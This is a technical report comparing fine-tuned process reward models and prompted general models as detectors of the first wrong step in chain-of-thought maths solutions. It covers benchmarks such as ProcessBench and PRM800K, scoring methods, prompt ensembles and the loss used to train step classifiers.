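# Fine-tuned specialists and prompted general models as detectors of errors in reasoning steps

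## What it means to find a wrong step

A language model usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers a hard problem. To check this reasoning, researchers split it into steps, most often one paragraph each. A single step can be wrong even when everything around it reads well. The mistake often makes the final answer wrong, but sometimes the answer is still correct.

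A second model can read the working and look for the wrong step. It can be a specialist, which is a model fine-tuned to judge reasoning, or a prompted judge, which is a general model instructed to check the steps but not trained for that job (some papers say "critic model"). The rest of this report covers which of the two catches more errors, and under what conditions.

Most specialists are process reward models, or PRMs, which give every step a score or a verdict. Some output only a probability for each step, while others write out a check first. Their training data can include outcome labels and step labels. An outcome label records only whether the final answer, or the solution as a whole, is right. For many maths problems, a program can produce this label by comparing the answer with a key. A step label records whether a single step is right, so somebody has to read the step. For *Let's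 Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is valid but subtly misleading.

### A worked example

The standard test of this skill is ProcessBench (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 maths solutions written by twelve open models. Experts marked the earliest wrong step, if any, in each solution. A detector gets the problem and the solution, and must return the number of that step, counting from 0, or −1 if it finds no error.

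One of the problems asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, went about it like this:

- Step 0: the cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: the cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: the cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

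That points to n = 28, which is wrong. Steps 0 and 1 are fine. Step 2 uses a real symmetry but writes the wrong formula for it. Symmetry about 180° means cos θ = cos(360° − θ), whereas cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The solution therefore drops a minus sign (cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos 28° about +0.88). With the right formula, cos 208° = cos 152°, so the answer is 152. The experts' label is 2. QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model that Zheng and colleagues prompted as a judge, also returned 2, after trying the solution's formula on 30° and getting two values of opposite sign.

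### Why the first error

Step 3 is awkward to grade because it correctly applies a true identity to a quantity that should not be there. Zheng and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a solver works out x = 2 where x should be 3, then does correct algebra with the 2. There is no good way to label those later lines as right or wrong, so in most tests the task is to find only the first error.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, make this precise by labelling prefixes instead of single steps. A prefix is the problem plus all the steps up to some point. It gets a 0 if it contains no error and a 1 if it contains any. Since adding more text cannot remove an error, the labels can go from 0 to 1 but never back, and the first error sits where they switch. For the cosine solution they run 0, 0, 1, 1. (This assumes a solver who does not go back and correct mistakes;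 solutions with backtracking need some extra handling.)

Another reason Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake was that they wanted to compare training on step labels with training on outcome labels. With this cut-off, both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in a flawed one.

The cut-off discards information about the later steps. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) keeps those steps and uses a separate label, "accumulation error", for a step that is valid in itself but rests on a false earlier one. Step 3 of the cosine solution would get that label.

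Even the first error can be hard to locate. A mistake may look plausible from the text before it alone and become apparent only several steps later, through its consequences. In that case, a detector that reads forwards and stops at the first step it rejects will name a step that is too late, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*.

People also struggle to find the wrong step. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts, added a fourth and fifth if they disagreed, and threw out about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three experts were unanimous on 66.7% of the grade-school problems and 47.8% of the hardest set. In a small pilot on physics problems, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found that pairs of annotators agreed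 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and 43% of the time on which step was wrong. Some of the misses that a test counts against a detector are probably disagreements of this sort.

### Scoring a detector

Plain accuracy depends at least as much on the test's mix of correct and flawed solutions as on the detector. A detector that passes 95% of correct solutions but locates the first error in only 10% of flawed ones is close to useless. On a test with nine correct solutions for every flawed one, its plain accuracy is still 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 87%. On an even mix, it falls to about 53%.

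ProcessBench scores use balanced F1 instead, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed items and the accuracy on correct items:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \, A_{\text{flawed}} \, A_{\text{correct}}}{A_{\text{flawed}} + A_{\text{correct}}}$$

A flawed item counts as a success only if the detector identifies the right step. For the detector above, the harmonic mean is 2(0.95)(0.10)/1.05, or about 0.18, whatever the mix of correct and flawed items. This mean stays near the smaller of the two numbers, so a detector that passes everything scores zero. One prompted judge in ProcessBench had similar results to the example, passing 95.6% of correct olympiad solutions and locating 9.1% of first errors.

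Scoring each step separately makes the problem worse. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that even a failed solution may contain mostly correct steps. A detector that approves all ten steps of a solution with one mistake is therefore right about nine of them. A PRM trained on such imbalanced labels also tends to approve wrong steps.

Detectors can also fail by rejecting nearly everything. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, one general model caught 97% of flawed solutions but accepted under 8% of correct ones. The two kinds of detector seem to err in opposite directions. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test built on logic and science problems, PRMs more often overlooked errors, while prompted general models more often flagged correct steps. Both kinds of error lower balanced F1, but the score does not show which kind a detector makes, so the two accuracies are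 useful as well.

Some papers report balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two rates, and usually count a flawed solution as caught if the detector flags it at all. This is much easier than identifying the exact wrong step. Across the eight judges in the physics study, mean balanced accuracy was 0.637, but the judges named the exact step in only 26% of flawed solutions. A single ranking should not mix the two types of score.

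### Right answers with wrong steps

A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the correct final answer, so an answer key can't catch every error. To measure how often this happens, Zheng and colleagues took a fixed number of solutions with correct final answers from each of four problem sets and counted how many contained an error.

| Problem set | Level | Right answers examined | With a wrong step |
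|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | competition | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 500 | 51.8% |

So on the hardest set, a right answer was no better than a coin toss as evidence of sound working. The solvers were open models from 2024 and earlier, though, and newer ones do better. Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and found an error in 24 of 154 solutions with right answers, about 16%. Most of these did no harm. The solver repaired the error or dropped that line of attack, or the false claim was a side remark, or a numerical slip was too small to matter. In only two of the 24 did the argument for the answer actually fail. (The subject and the rules for counting errors differ from ProcessBench,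 so the drop from 52% to 16% is only a rough guide.)

In one of those two cases, the question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model reasoned about an amplitude instead and concluded "down". This was the correct answer because the mute's added mass happens to lower the frequency too.

An outcome label marks the violin solution as fully correct, and a detector that has the answer key may do so too. Yeadon and colleagues calculated that a checker that only compared final answers with the key would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on their data without catching any of the 24. A program can check the arithmetic. *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, includes an automatic check that flagged arithmetic slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of the correct answers from its five best models. However, a solution that misstates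 a rule but still computes the right number passes all these checks.

Three kinds of mistake have less to do with calculation. A hallucination is a claim in a step that contradicts known facts or that nothing in the problem or the world supports. Li, Luo and Du (2024) call these cases factual inconsistency and fabrication in *FG-PRM*. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) defines a misinterpretation as a misreading of the question or of its quantities, conditions or goals. An irrelevant premise is a statement in the problem or an earlier step that is not needed to verify the conclusion.

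### What checking steps is for

Much of the interest in wrong steps comes from scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work matches or exceeds what people can produce. Human checking gets more expensive as the working gets longer, and experts may need a model's help on tasks at the edge of their ability, according to a survey of the field, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). In a small-scale example, ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training but worked slowly and hesitantly until they got reference solutions. A reliable detector would let people supervise work that they could not check line by line. Several proposed forms of oversight, including debate between models and model-written critiques, depend on some reader being able to spot flawed reasoning.

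Checking written steps can show whether the argument holds up, but not whether the steps reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual steps mattered by restarting a model many times from each point in its working and counting how often it arrived at the same answer. Two steps in one geometry solution raised the possibility of a mistake in nearly the same words. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Prompted judges could only partly identify the steps that mattered, and a model fine-tuned for the task did well on solutions with wrong answers but poorly on those with right ones.

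### What a fair comparison must state

A claim that specialists beat prompted judges, or the reverse, is hard to interpret without knowing the base model, the computation used per verdict, the training labels, and how much the test data differ from the training data.

The base model is the model from which a specialist was trained. If a specialist built on a small model loses to a prompted judge several times its size, training may still have helped a great deal, but less than the judge's extra size did. A cleaner design uses the same base model for the specialist and the judge, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) does when it compares a trained PRM with a prompted judge, with the same prompt template for each.

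The amount of computation per verdict can differ greatly. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues scored all the steps in a single pass over the solution, without generating any text. A prompted judge may write pages before giving a verdict, and may be run several times. Zheng and colleagues ran their open judges eight times per solution and took the majority verdict. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, made up to twelve calls per proof and accepted the proof if at least eight were favourable. They also found that the wording of the prompt matters a lot. One strict step-by-step prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, so a prompted judge's weak result may be due to its prompt.

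Training labels may come from people, from another model, or from final answers alone, and these sources differ greatly in cost and in what they measure. One popular automatic method continues the solution many times from a given step and counts how many continuations end in the right answer. Jia and colleagues object that this measures how likely the solver is to reach the right answer from that step, not whether the step is correct, so a solver that often recovers from mistakes will give bad steps high scores.

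Training and test data can differ in subject, difficulty, the models that wrote the solutions, and, less obviously, the rule for what counts as an error. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. The training labels in *LeanPRM* (2026), which come from translating proofs into a language that a computer can check, mark the first step that lacks a justification, whether or not the step is true. As training went on, the number of ProcessBench solutions in which this detector flagged an error too early rose from 158 to 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* attributes the rise to the clash between the two rules but does not test this directly. If this explanation is right, the detector lost points on ProcessBench because it was getting better at applying the rule in its labels.

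## Asking a general model to check the steps

The simplest way to use a general model as a detector is to number the steps of a solution and ask for the number of the first wrong one. In the ProcessBench tests, Zheng and colleagues told each model to critique the numbered paragraphs step by step and finish with the index of the earliest error. The model can write any amount of reasoning before the index, but only the index is scored.

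Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same judge can disagree. ProcessBench uses a majority vote over eight runs to reduce this variation. Zheng and colleagues also published results from a single run per solution, and the table compares both methods by average balanced F1 over the four problem sets.

| Judge | Single answer | Vote over eight |
|---|---|---|
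| QwQ-32B-Preview | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 58.5 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 55.1 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 44.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.8 | 32.6 |

QwQ-32B-Preview, the only reasoning model of the five, improved by far the most with voting. Voting may not account for all of that gain, because the single answers used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word and can make a long chain of reasoning repeat itself. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did worse with voting. It often reported errors where there were none, and a vote amplifies whatever answer is most common. It accepted 66% of the correct grade-school solutions with a single answer and 33% with the vote.

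### One question or many

A judge can also assess each step separately. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, compared three ways of asking a judge to find mistakes. They used 2,186 chains of thought that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and matching brackets. In the first method, which took the least compute, the judge read the whole chain and immediately gave the number of the first mistake. In the second, it answered yes or no about each step in a separate call. In the third, which took the most compute, it also wrote out its reasoning in each of those calls. GPT-4 did best of the five models, and got 39.8%, 52.9% and 43.4% of the chains right under the three methods, respectively.

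These are plain accuracies on a collection where most chains contain a mistake, so they favor methods that flag errors often. On chains without mistakes, accuracy was considerably lower for the method that used the most model calls than for the one that used the fewest. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra call adds another chance of a false alarm. For example, if a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, a correct ten-step chain has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing.

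The mistakes weren't subtle, since annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where they were on four of the tasks (a program labelled most of the fifth). PaLM 2 could often fix its own mistakes once it was given their location, so in 2023 the main obstacle to correcting errors was finding them. Tyen and colleagues had the model rewrite the wrong step until it produced something different, then continue. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and spoiled at most 11% of the right ones. With randomly chosen locations, it corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers.

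That made a specialist attractive. Tyen and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each task. It beat a much larger prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five. However, this comparison was harsh on the larger model, which used the prompt that takes the least compute and was its worst overall. If the larger model instead uses the best of its three prompts for each task, the specialist wins on three tasks and loses badly on one (6% against 38% on logical deduction). This second comparison is generous to the larger model, because the prompts are picked after seeing the results.

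### What has changed since 2023

The biggest change is probably the arrival of models trained to reason at length before they answer. On ProcessBench in late 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, one such model, averaged a balanced F1 of 87.9, while GPT-4o averaged 61.9. Both gave one answer per solution.

Better prompts have helped too. Even with its best prompt, GPT-4 in 2023 got only 44% of the bracket-matching chains right. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, worked on a similar bracket-matching task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised its accuracy from 63% to 91% without touching its weights. They trained a smaller model to write the prompts, and rewarded it when Gemini's answers improved. Over the course of training, the prompts changed from telling Gemini to be an expert to giving it a strict procedure for tracking the state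 of the brackets. (The test had fewer than 50 items, so both percentages are rough.)

General models without long reasoning were still weak at finding wrong steps in 2025. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models flawed maths solutions and asked for the first wrong step. GPT-4o found it in 54.5% of grade-school solutions and 39.3% of competition-level ones. Adding the reference solution to the prompt raised these figures only to 63.6% and 43.7%.

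A reference solution often uses a different method from the solution under review, so their lines don't match up. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first rewrite the flawed solution into a correct one that kept the same method, then compare the two. GPT-4o reached 64.6% and 49.4% this way. Across the models, the ability to solve a problem correlated only weakly with the ability to find the error in someone else's attempt. All the solutions in this test were flawed, so it did not penalize models that tend to flag correct solutions as wrong.

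### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that has to answer immediately must reach its verdict in the computation for a single word. If it writes first, it can redo a calculation or try an example and base its verdict on the result. In the cosine problem, QwQ-32B-Preview found the error by substituting 30° into the false formula. Zheng and colleagues think this extra reasoning is why the best prompted judges beat the PRMs of the time.

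Writing out the checks doesn't always improve accuracy, though. When GPT-4 wrote out its check of each step in experiments by Tyen and colleagues, its accuracy rose from 65% to 91% on a task about tracking objects as people swap them, but fell from 68% to 10% on logical deduction. On deduction, its score for deciding whether a chain had any mistake also fell, to far below what it would have got by flagging every chain. It must therefore have accepted most of the chains with wrong answers, so false alarms can't explain the drop. Tracking swaps is bookkeeping, which is easier on paper. When checking deductions in writing, GPT-4 apparently did little more than accept the argument.

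### Reading the verdict from probabilities

Another way to get a verdict from a judge is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5. The model normally prints the most probable score, so it would print 5 for a solution with probability 0.6 on 5 and 0.4 on 4, and also for one with 0.9 on 5 and 0.1 on 4. The averages are 4.6 and 4.9, so they rank the second solution higher even though both printed scores are 5.

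Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, beat taking the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. These probabilities became less informative when the judge reasoned first. Asking GPT-4o for a brief explanation before the score cut the standard deviation of its score distributions from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the explanation commits the model to one line of thought. With averaged scores, judges did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. This is weak evidence about long reasoning on maths, because the explanations were short and the tests were about which of two replies people prefer. It does suggest that a probability read after the reasoning mostly reflects how that one chain of reasoning went. Running the judge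 several times gives a better idea of how uncertain it is.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combine the two. Their judge analyses a pair of solutions and then scores each of them, and they average over the score probabilities, over repeated runs and over several criteria:

$$\text{reward}=\frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k}\Big(\sum_{s} s\;p_{ck}(s)\Big)$$

Here C is the number of criteria and K the number of runs. The inner sum is the average score for one criterion c in one run k, with each possible score s weighted by its probability p.

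In one of their examples, an AI agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. Two attempts produced faster queries, but only one had checked its output properly against the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the pair 100 times. With printed scores from 1 to 5, it preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With averages over the same five scores, there were no ties, and it preferred the correct attempt 69 times and the failed one 31 times. A 20-point scale raised the 69 to 77. (Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices, so the real gain is smaller than a jump from 12 to 77 suggests.)

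On a larger sample of such pairs, one run with averaged scores was about as accurate as sixteen runs with printed scores. Splitting the question into three criteria also helped a little, giving 78.3% accuracy compared with 75% to 76% for any single criterion.

The method needs the probabilities, which some closed models, including GPT-5.5, do not provide. Kwok and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 write the analysis and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. This raised accuracy for single runs from 74.9% to 80.1%.

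Most of these tests compare two whole attempts by an agent, and none involves locating an error. The test closest to maths involves picking the best of several solutions to problems from the AIME, an American school competition. The method raised the share of correct answers from 71.5% to 90.0%, compared with 83.3% for an ordinary judge that scored each solution separately.

### Six judges on olympiad proofs

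Naik and colleagues tested prompted judges on harder material, proofs of olympiad-level problems. Language models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. The judges were two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run at low and high reasoning effort, and four smaller open models. These were OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 35 billion and 122 billion.

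The proofs came from three collections, IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench. If experts had graded a proof from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. The judges gave one verdict per proof and did not have to locate errors, so their scores aren't comparable with those on ProcessBench.

Averaged over all proofs and prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. On average, small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than frontier models, which accounted for almost all of the accuracy gap between the two groups. Their rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

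The small models were also less self-consistent. Naik and colleagues measured this as the share of proofs on which a judge gives the same verdict three times in a row, and the small models were up to 25% behind. Higher reasoning effort made every model more consistent. (Consistency means little without accuracy, since a judge that rejects everything is perfectly consistent.)

Each judge worked with three prompts: one with almost no grading instructions, one with a seven-point rubric, and one with instructions to check each step strictly. The choice of prompt affected every judge's accuracy. The strict prompt caused the largest drop, 27.3% for GPT-5.2 (at high reasoning effort), which is more than twice the gap between the best and worst judges.

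With the strict prompt, the judges rejected far too many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that a judge working step by step misses how the whole proof fits together and so flags apparent problems that other parts of the proof resolve.

### Copying the error, or repairing it

Naik and colleagues read the judges' written reasoning to see why small models let flawed proofs through, and found two patterns that were common in all the models. In the first, the judge repeats the flawed argument. For example, one proof combined some inequalities in an invalid way, and GPT-OSS-120B combined them the same way and approved the proof. In the second, the judge repairs the proof without saying so. When a different proof left its case analysis incomplete, the judge made up the missing justification and passed the proof without mentioning the gap.

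Silent repair is awkward because it uses real mathematical ability. A judge that can easily fill a gap may not treat it as a gap. Srivatsa and colleagues report a similar case, in which Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving problems, had to correct flawed solutions given the reference solution. It often left the first error in place and added false steps later to reach the known answer. In the example they print, the model could do the faulty step correctly when it solved the problem on its own.

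"Proof Repair", one of the prompts in the study by Naik and colleagues, uses the judge's habit of repairing proofs to detect errors. It tells the judge to act as an editor and try to fix the proof. If the judge can name a specific change that the proof needs, the verdict is "incorrect".

### An ensemble of prompts, and the labels behind it

An automated search produced "Proof Repair". Naik and colleagues took 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 of them flawed, and had GPT-5 Mini describe the errors using the reference proofs and grading rubrics. They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and revise prompts for GPT-OSS-120B until at least one prompt caught each error for the right reason.

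Together, the resulting 12 prompts caught 137 of the 140 errors. No single prompt came close to that, and the strictest, which instructs the judge to assume that the proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, caught 108. This shows that the small model could recognise nearly all of the errors when given the right prompt for each. The set is still not a good judge, because some of the prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

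A second search therefore aimed for balanced accuracy and produced the ensemble of twelve calls with a threshold of eight. Five of the calls repeat one general grading prompt. The other seven use different specialised prompts, for example to check that each theorem's conditions hold or that the proof establishes exactly what the problem asks. "Proof Repair" is not among them. To reach the threshold, a proof needs at least one acceptance from the general calls and at least three from the specialised ones.

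With this ensemble, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, and its self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The starting figures come from the best of the three original prompts for that model. With the ensemble, its balanced accuracy on ProofBench was higher than that of both frontier models, although it made twelve calls per verdict and they made one.

The extra calls alone do not explain the ensemble's gain. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times did not match the ensemble, even with the best possible threshold. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt also fell short, performing about as well as the ordinary prompt. Twelve runs of one prompt tend to miss the same errors, while prompts that look for different things make less correlated mistakes. On a doubtful proof, the vote count from repeated runs can also land above the threshold in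 one trial and below it in the next.

None of this changed the judge's weights, but it did use labels. The searches relied on human grades for the 200 proofs, error descriptions based on reference solutions, and another 400 proofs for choosing the final version. The prompts that Sayana and colleagues learned for Gemini also came from examples with known answers. Part of a prompted judge's score may therefore come from labelled data, as a specialist's does, so a fair comparison has to count the labels on both sides and keep the tuning data apart from the test data. The 200 proofs came from one of the three collections that Naik and colleagues report results on, so the gains on the other two are better evidence that the ensemble works on new proofs.

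## Training a step classifier on human labels

Training a step classifier uses human labels to change the weights of an ordinary language model, whereas a prompted judge uses labelled data mostly through its prompt. The trained classifier reads a solution and gives each step a probability of being correct, without generating text.

### From language model to classifier

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which reflects everything read so far. A final layer, the language-modelling head, turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a step classifier, researchers usually replace this head and keep the rest of the model.

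*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a typical design. A special marker token follows each step, so the model reads the problem, the first step, a marker, the second step, another marker, and so on. At each marker, a small two-layer network takes the hidden state and outputs two numbers, a for "correct" and b for "wrong". The softmax function converts them into a probability that step t is correct:

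$$p_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{e^{a_t} + e^{b_t}}$$

The model processes text from left to right, so this probability depends only on the problem and the steps up to t.

Other designs differ slightly. Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, using the line break after each step as the marker. Lightman and colleagues kept the original head and trained the model to predict a label, as a single token, at the end of each step. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) works in much the same way, with a special token that means "no error", and calls the result a generative PRM. The name is misleading because a model that only predicts a label token is a step classifier, and most papers now reserve "generative PRM" for models that write out a check.

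### The loss

During training, each probability meets a human label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. (The prefix labels in the cosine example ran the other way.) The usual measure of the mismatch is binary cross-entropy, summed over the labelled steps:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \big[\, y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t) \,\big]$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given step. If the step is correct, the loss is −log p, which is about 0.11 when the model gives the step a 0.9 probability of being correct and about 2.3 when it gives 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss, and training adjusts the weights to make them rarer.

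Li and colleagues print this formula in *FG-PRM* without the minus sign and with an extra logarithm in front of the first label. The extra logarithm would remove the term for correct steps, since log 1 is 0, and make the term for wrong steps undefined, since log 0 does not exist. The printed version is presumably a misprint, not the formula they used.

If the labels stop at the first error, the loss has a second meaning. Read each p as the chance that a step is right given that all earlier ones are. The probability that the first error is at step j is then

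$$P(j) = (1-p_j)\prod_{t<j} p_t$$

and the probability of no error is the product of all the p's. The negative logarithm of P(j) is exactly the cross-entropy summed up to step j. So training on labels up to the first mistake amounts to making the true position of that mistake as probable as possible.

### From scores to a located error

The cosine solution from ProcessBench has four steps, and its first error is at step 2. Suppose a classifier gave it the scores below. The scores are invented, and the last column follows from them.

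| Step | Probability correct (invented) | Probability that the first error is here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.652 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.112 |
| No error | | 0.168 |

The verdict is usually the first step that scores below a set threshold, or −1 if none does. A threshold of 0.5 correctly gives step 2. A threshold of 0.25 gives −1 and misses the error, while 0.97 gives step 1, which is too early. As a training example, this solution would contribute a loss of −log 0.652, or about 0.43, nearly all of it from step 2.

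The threshold matters because both missed errors and false alarms lower balanced F1. For two PRMs that output scores instead of verdicts, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best balanced F1 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, then used it on all four parts. This helps those PRMs a little on the grade-school problems, where the tuning and test data are the same, and may hurt them on olympiad problems if their scores there tend to be higher or lower.

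Another option is to return the most probable outcome in the last column. In the example this also gives step 2, but the two rules can disagree on long solutions, because a threshold checks each step separately and ignores how small chances of error add up. If each of ten steps scores 0.8, every step passes a threshold of 0.5. However, the probability that all ten are correct is only about 0.11, and the most probable single outcome is an error at the first step, at 0.20.

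Lightman and colleagues rank whole solutions by multiplying the step probabilities, which gives 0.168 here. Taking the lowest step score instead made little difference in their tests. The product is slightly biased against solutions with many steps.

### The first human step labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of step labels with outcome labels. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained an incorrect statement or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution.

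After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Uesato and colleagues used only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, to make the most of a small budget. Outcome labels cost almost nothing by comparison, so the model trained on them used 96 solutions for each of about 7,100 problems.

They then used each trained model to choose among 96 new solutions per test problem by weighting the solutions' votes on the final answer. The table also includes a plain majority vote. The last column counts chosen solutions that had the right answer but at least one wrong step.

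| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Model trained on outcome labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The step labels helped only slightly, if at all. The figures in the last column come from human ratings and are very noisy. The 3.5% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether an error counts when only one rater sees it or only when both do. The step-trained model also started from the weights of the outcome-trained one, so it was trained on both kinds of label.

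Surprisingly, the outcome-trained model had partly learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this result may be specific to maths, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

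### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison six months later with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition math problems. Before filtering, there were 1,085,590 labels, including some for quality control and some on solutions that an annotator could not finish.

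The data files code the labels as 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative. According to the annotators' instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, even a true one whose computations are too hard to check. Most users of the data reduce the three labels to two. Lightman and colleagues count neutral steps as correct, as do Zheng and colleagues.

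In the first phase, annotators chose among several alternative next steps and could write their own if all were bad. Solutions often had long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress. This phase produced only about 5% of the labels. In the second phase, annotators received complete solutions and stopped labeling at the first negative step.

#### Choosing what to label

Most of the solutions in PRM800K are what Lightman and colleagues call convincing wrong answers. The solver generated many solutions to each problem, a program picked out those with wrong final answers, and annotators labeled the ones that the current classifier scored highest. A wrong final answer means there is a mistake somewhere, and a high score means the classifier missed it, so a human label on such a solution should teach it something. In the second phase, Lightman and colleagues repeated this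 process for ten rounds, retraining the classifier on the newest data between rounds.

Selecting data in this way is a form of active learning. To estimate its value without paying for more human labels, Lightman and colleagues used their large classifier to label training data for a much smaller one. By their calculation, random sampling would have needed about 2.6 times as many labels as selection for the same gain. This figure comes from the slopes of fitted lines, and the largest selected dataset fell slightly below its line. They had retrained the selecting model while collecting PRM800K, but in the small experiments retraining brought no benefit and made training unstable for reasons they could not find.

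A later version, described by Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, keeps and labels only the examples on which the classifier is least certain. An expensive reasoning model provides the labels instead of a person.

#### What the labels bought

In the main test, the solver generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the solution the classifier scored highest had the right answer on 78.2% of problems. Choosing with a model trained on outcome labels gave 72.4%, and taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. On 234 recent questions from school exams and competitions, some in physics and chemistry, the corresponding figures with 100 solutions per question were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

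The outcome-trained model had about ten times as much training data, and that data wasn't selected for convincing mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison of small models trained on the same solutions. One got step labels from the large classifier, another got that classifier's verdict on each whole solution, and a third got only a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. Whole-solution verdicts came second, probably because the large classifier caught some solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, which the answer check accepted.

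This seems to conflict with the near-tie that Uesato and colleagues found. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their curves, a small number of step labels does about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and a large number of step labels does better.

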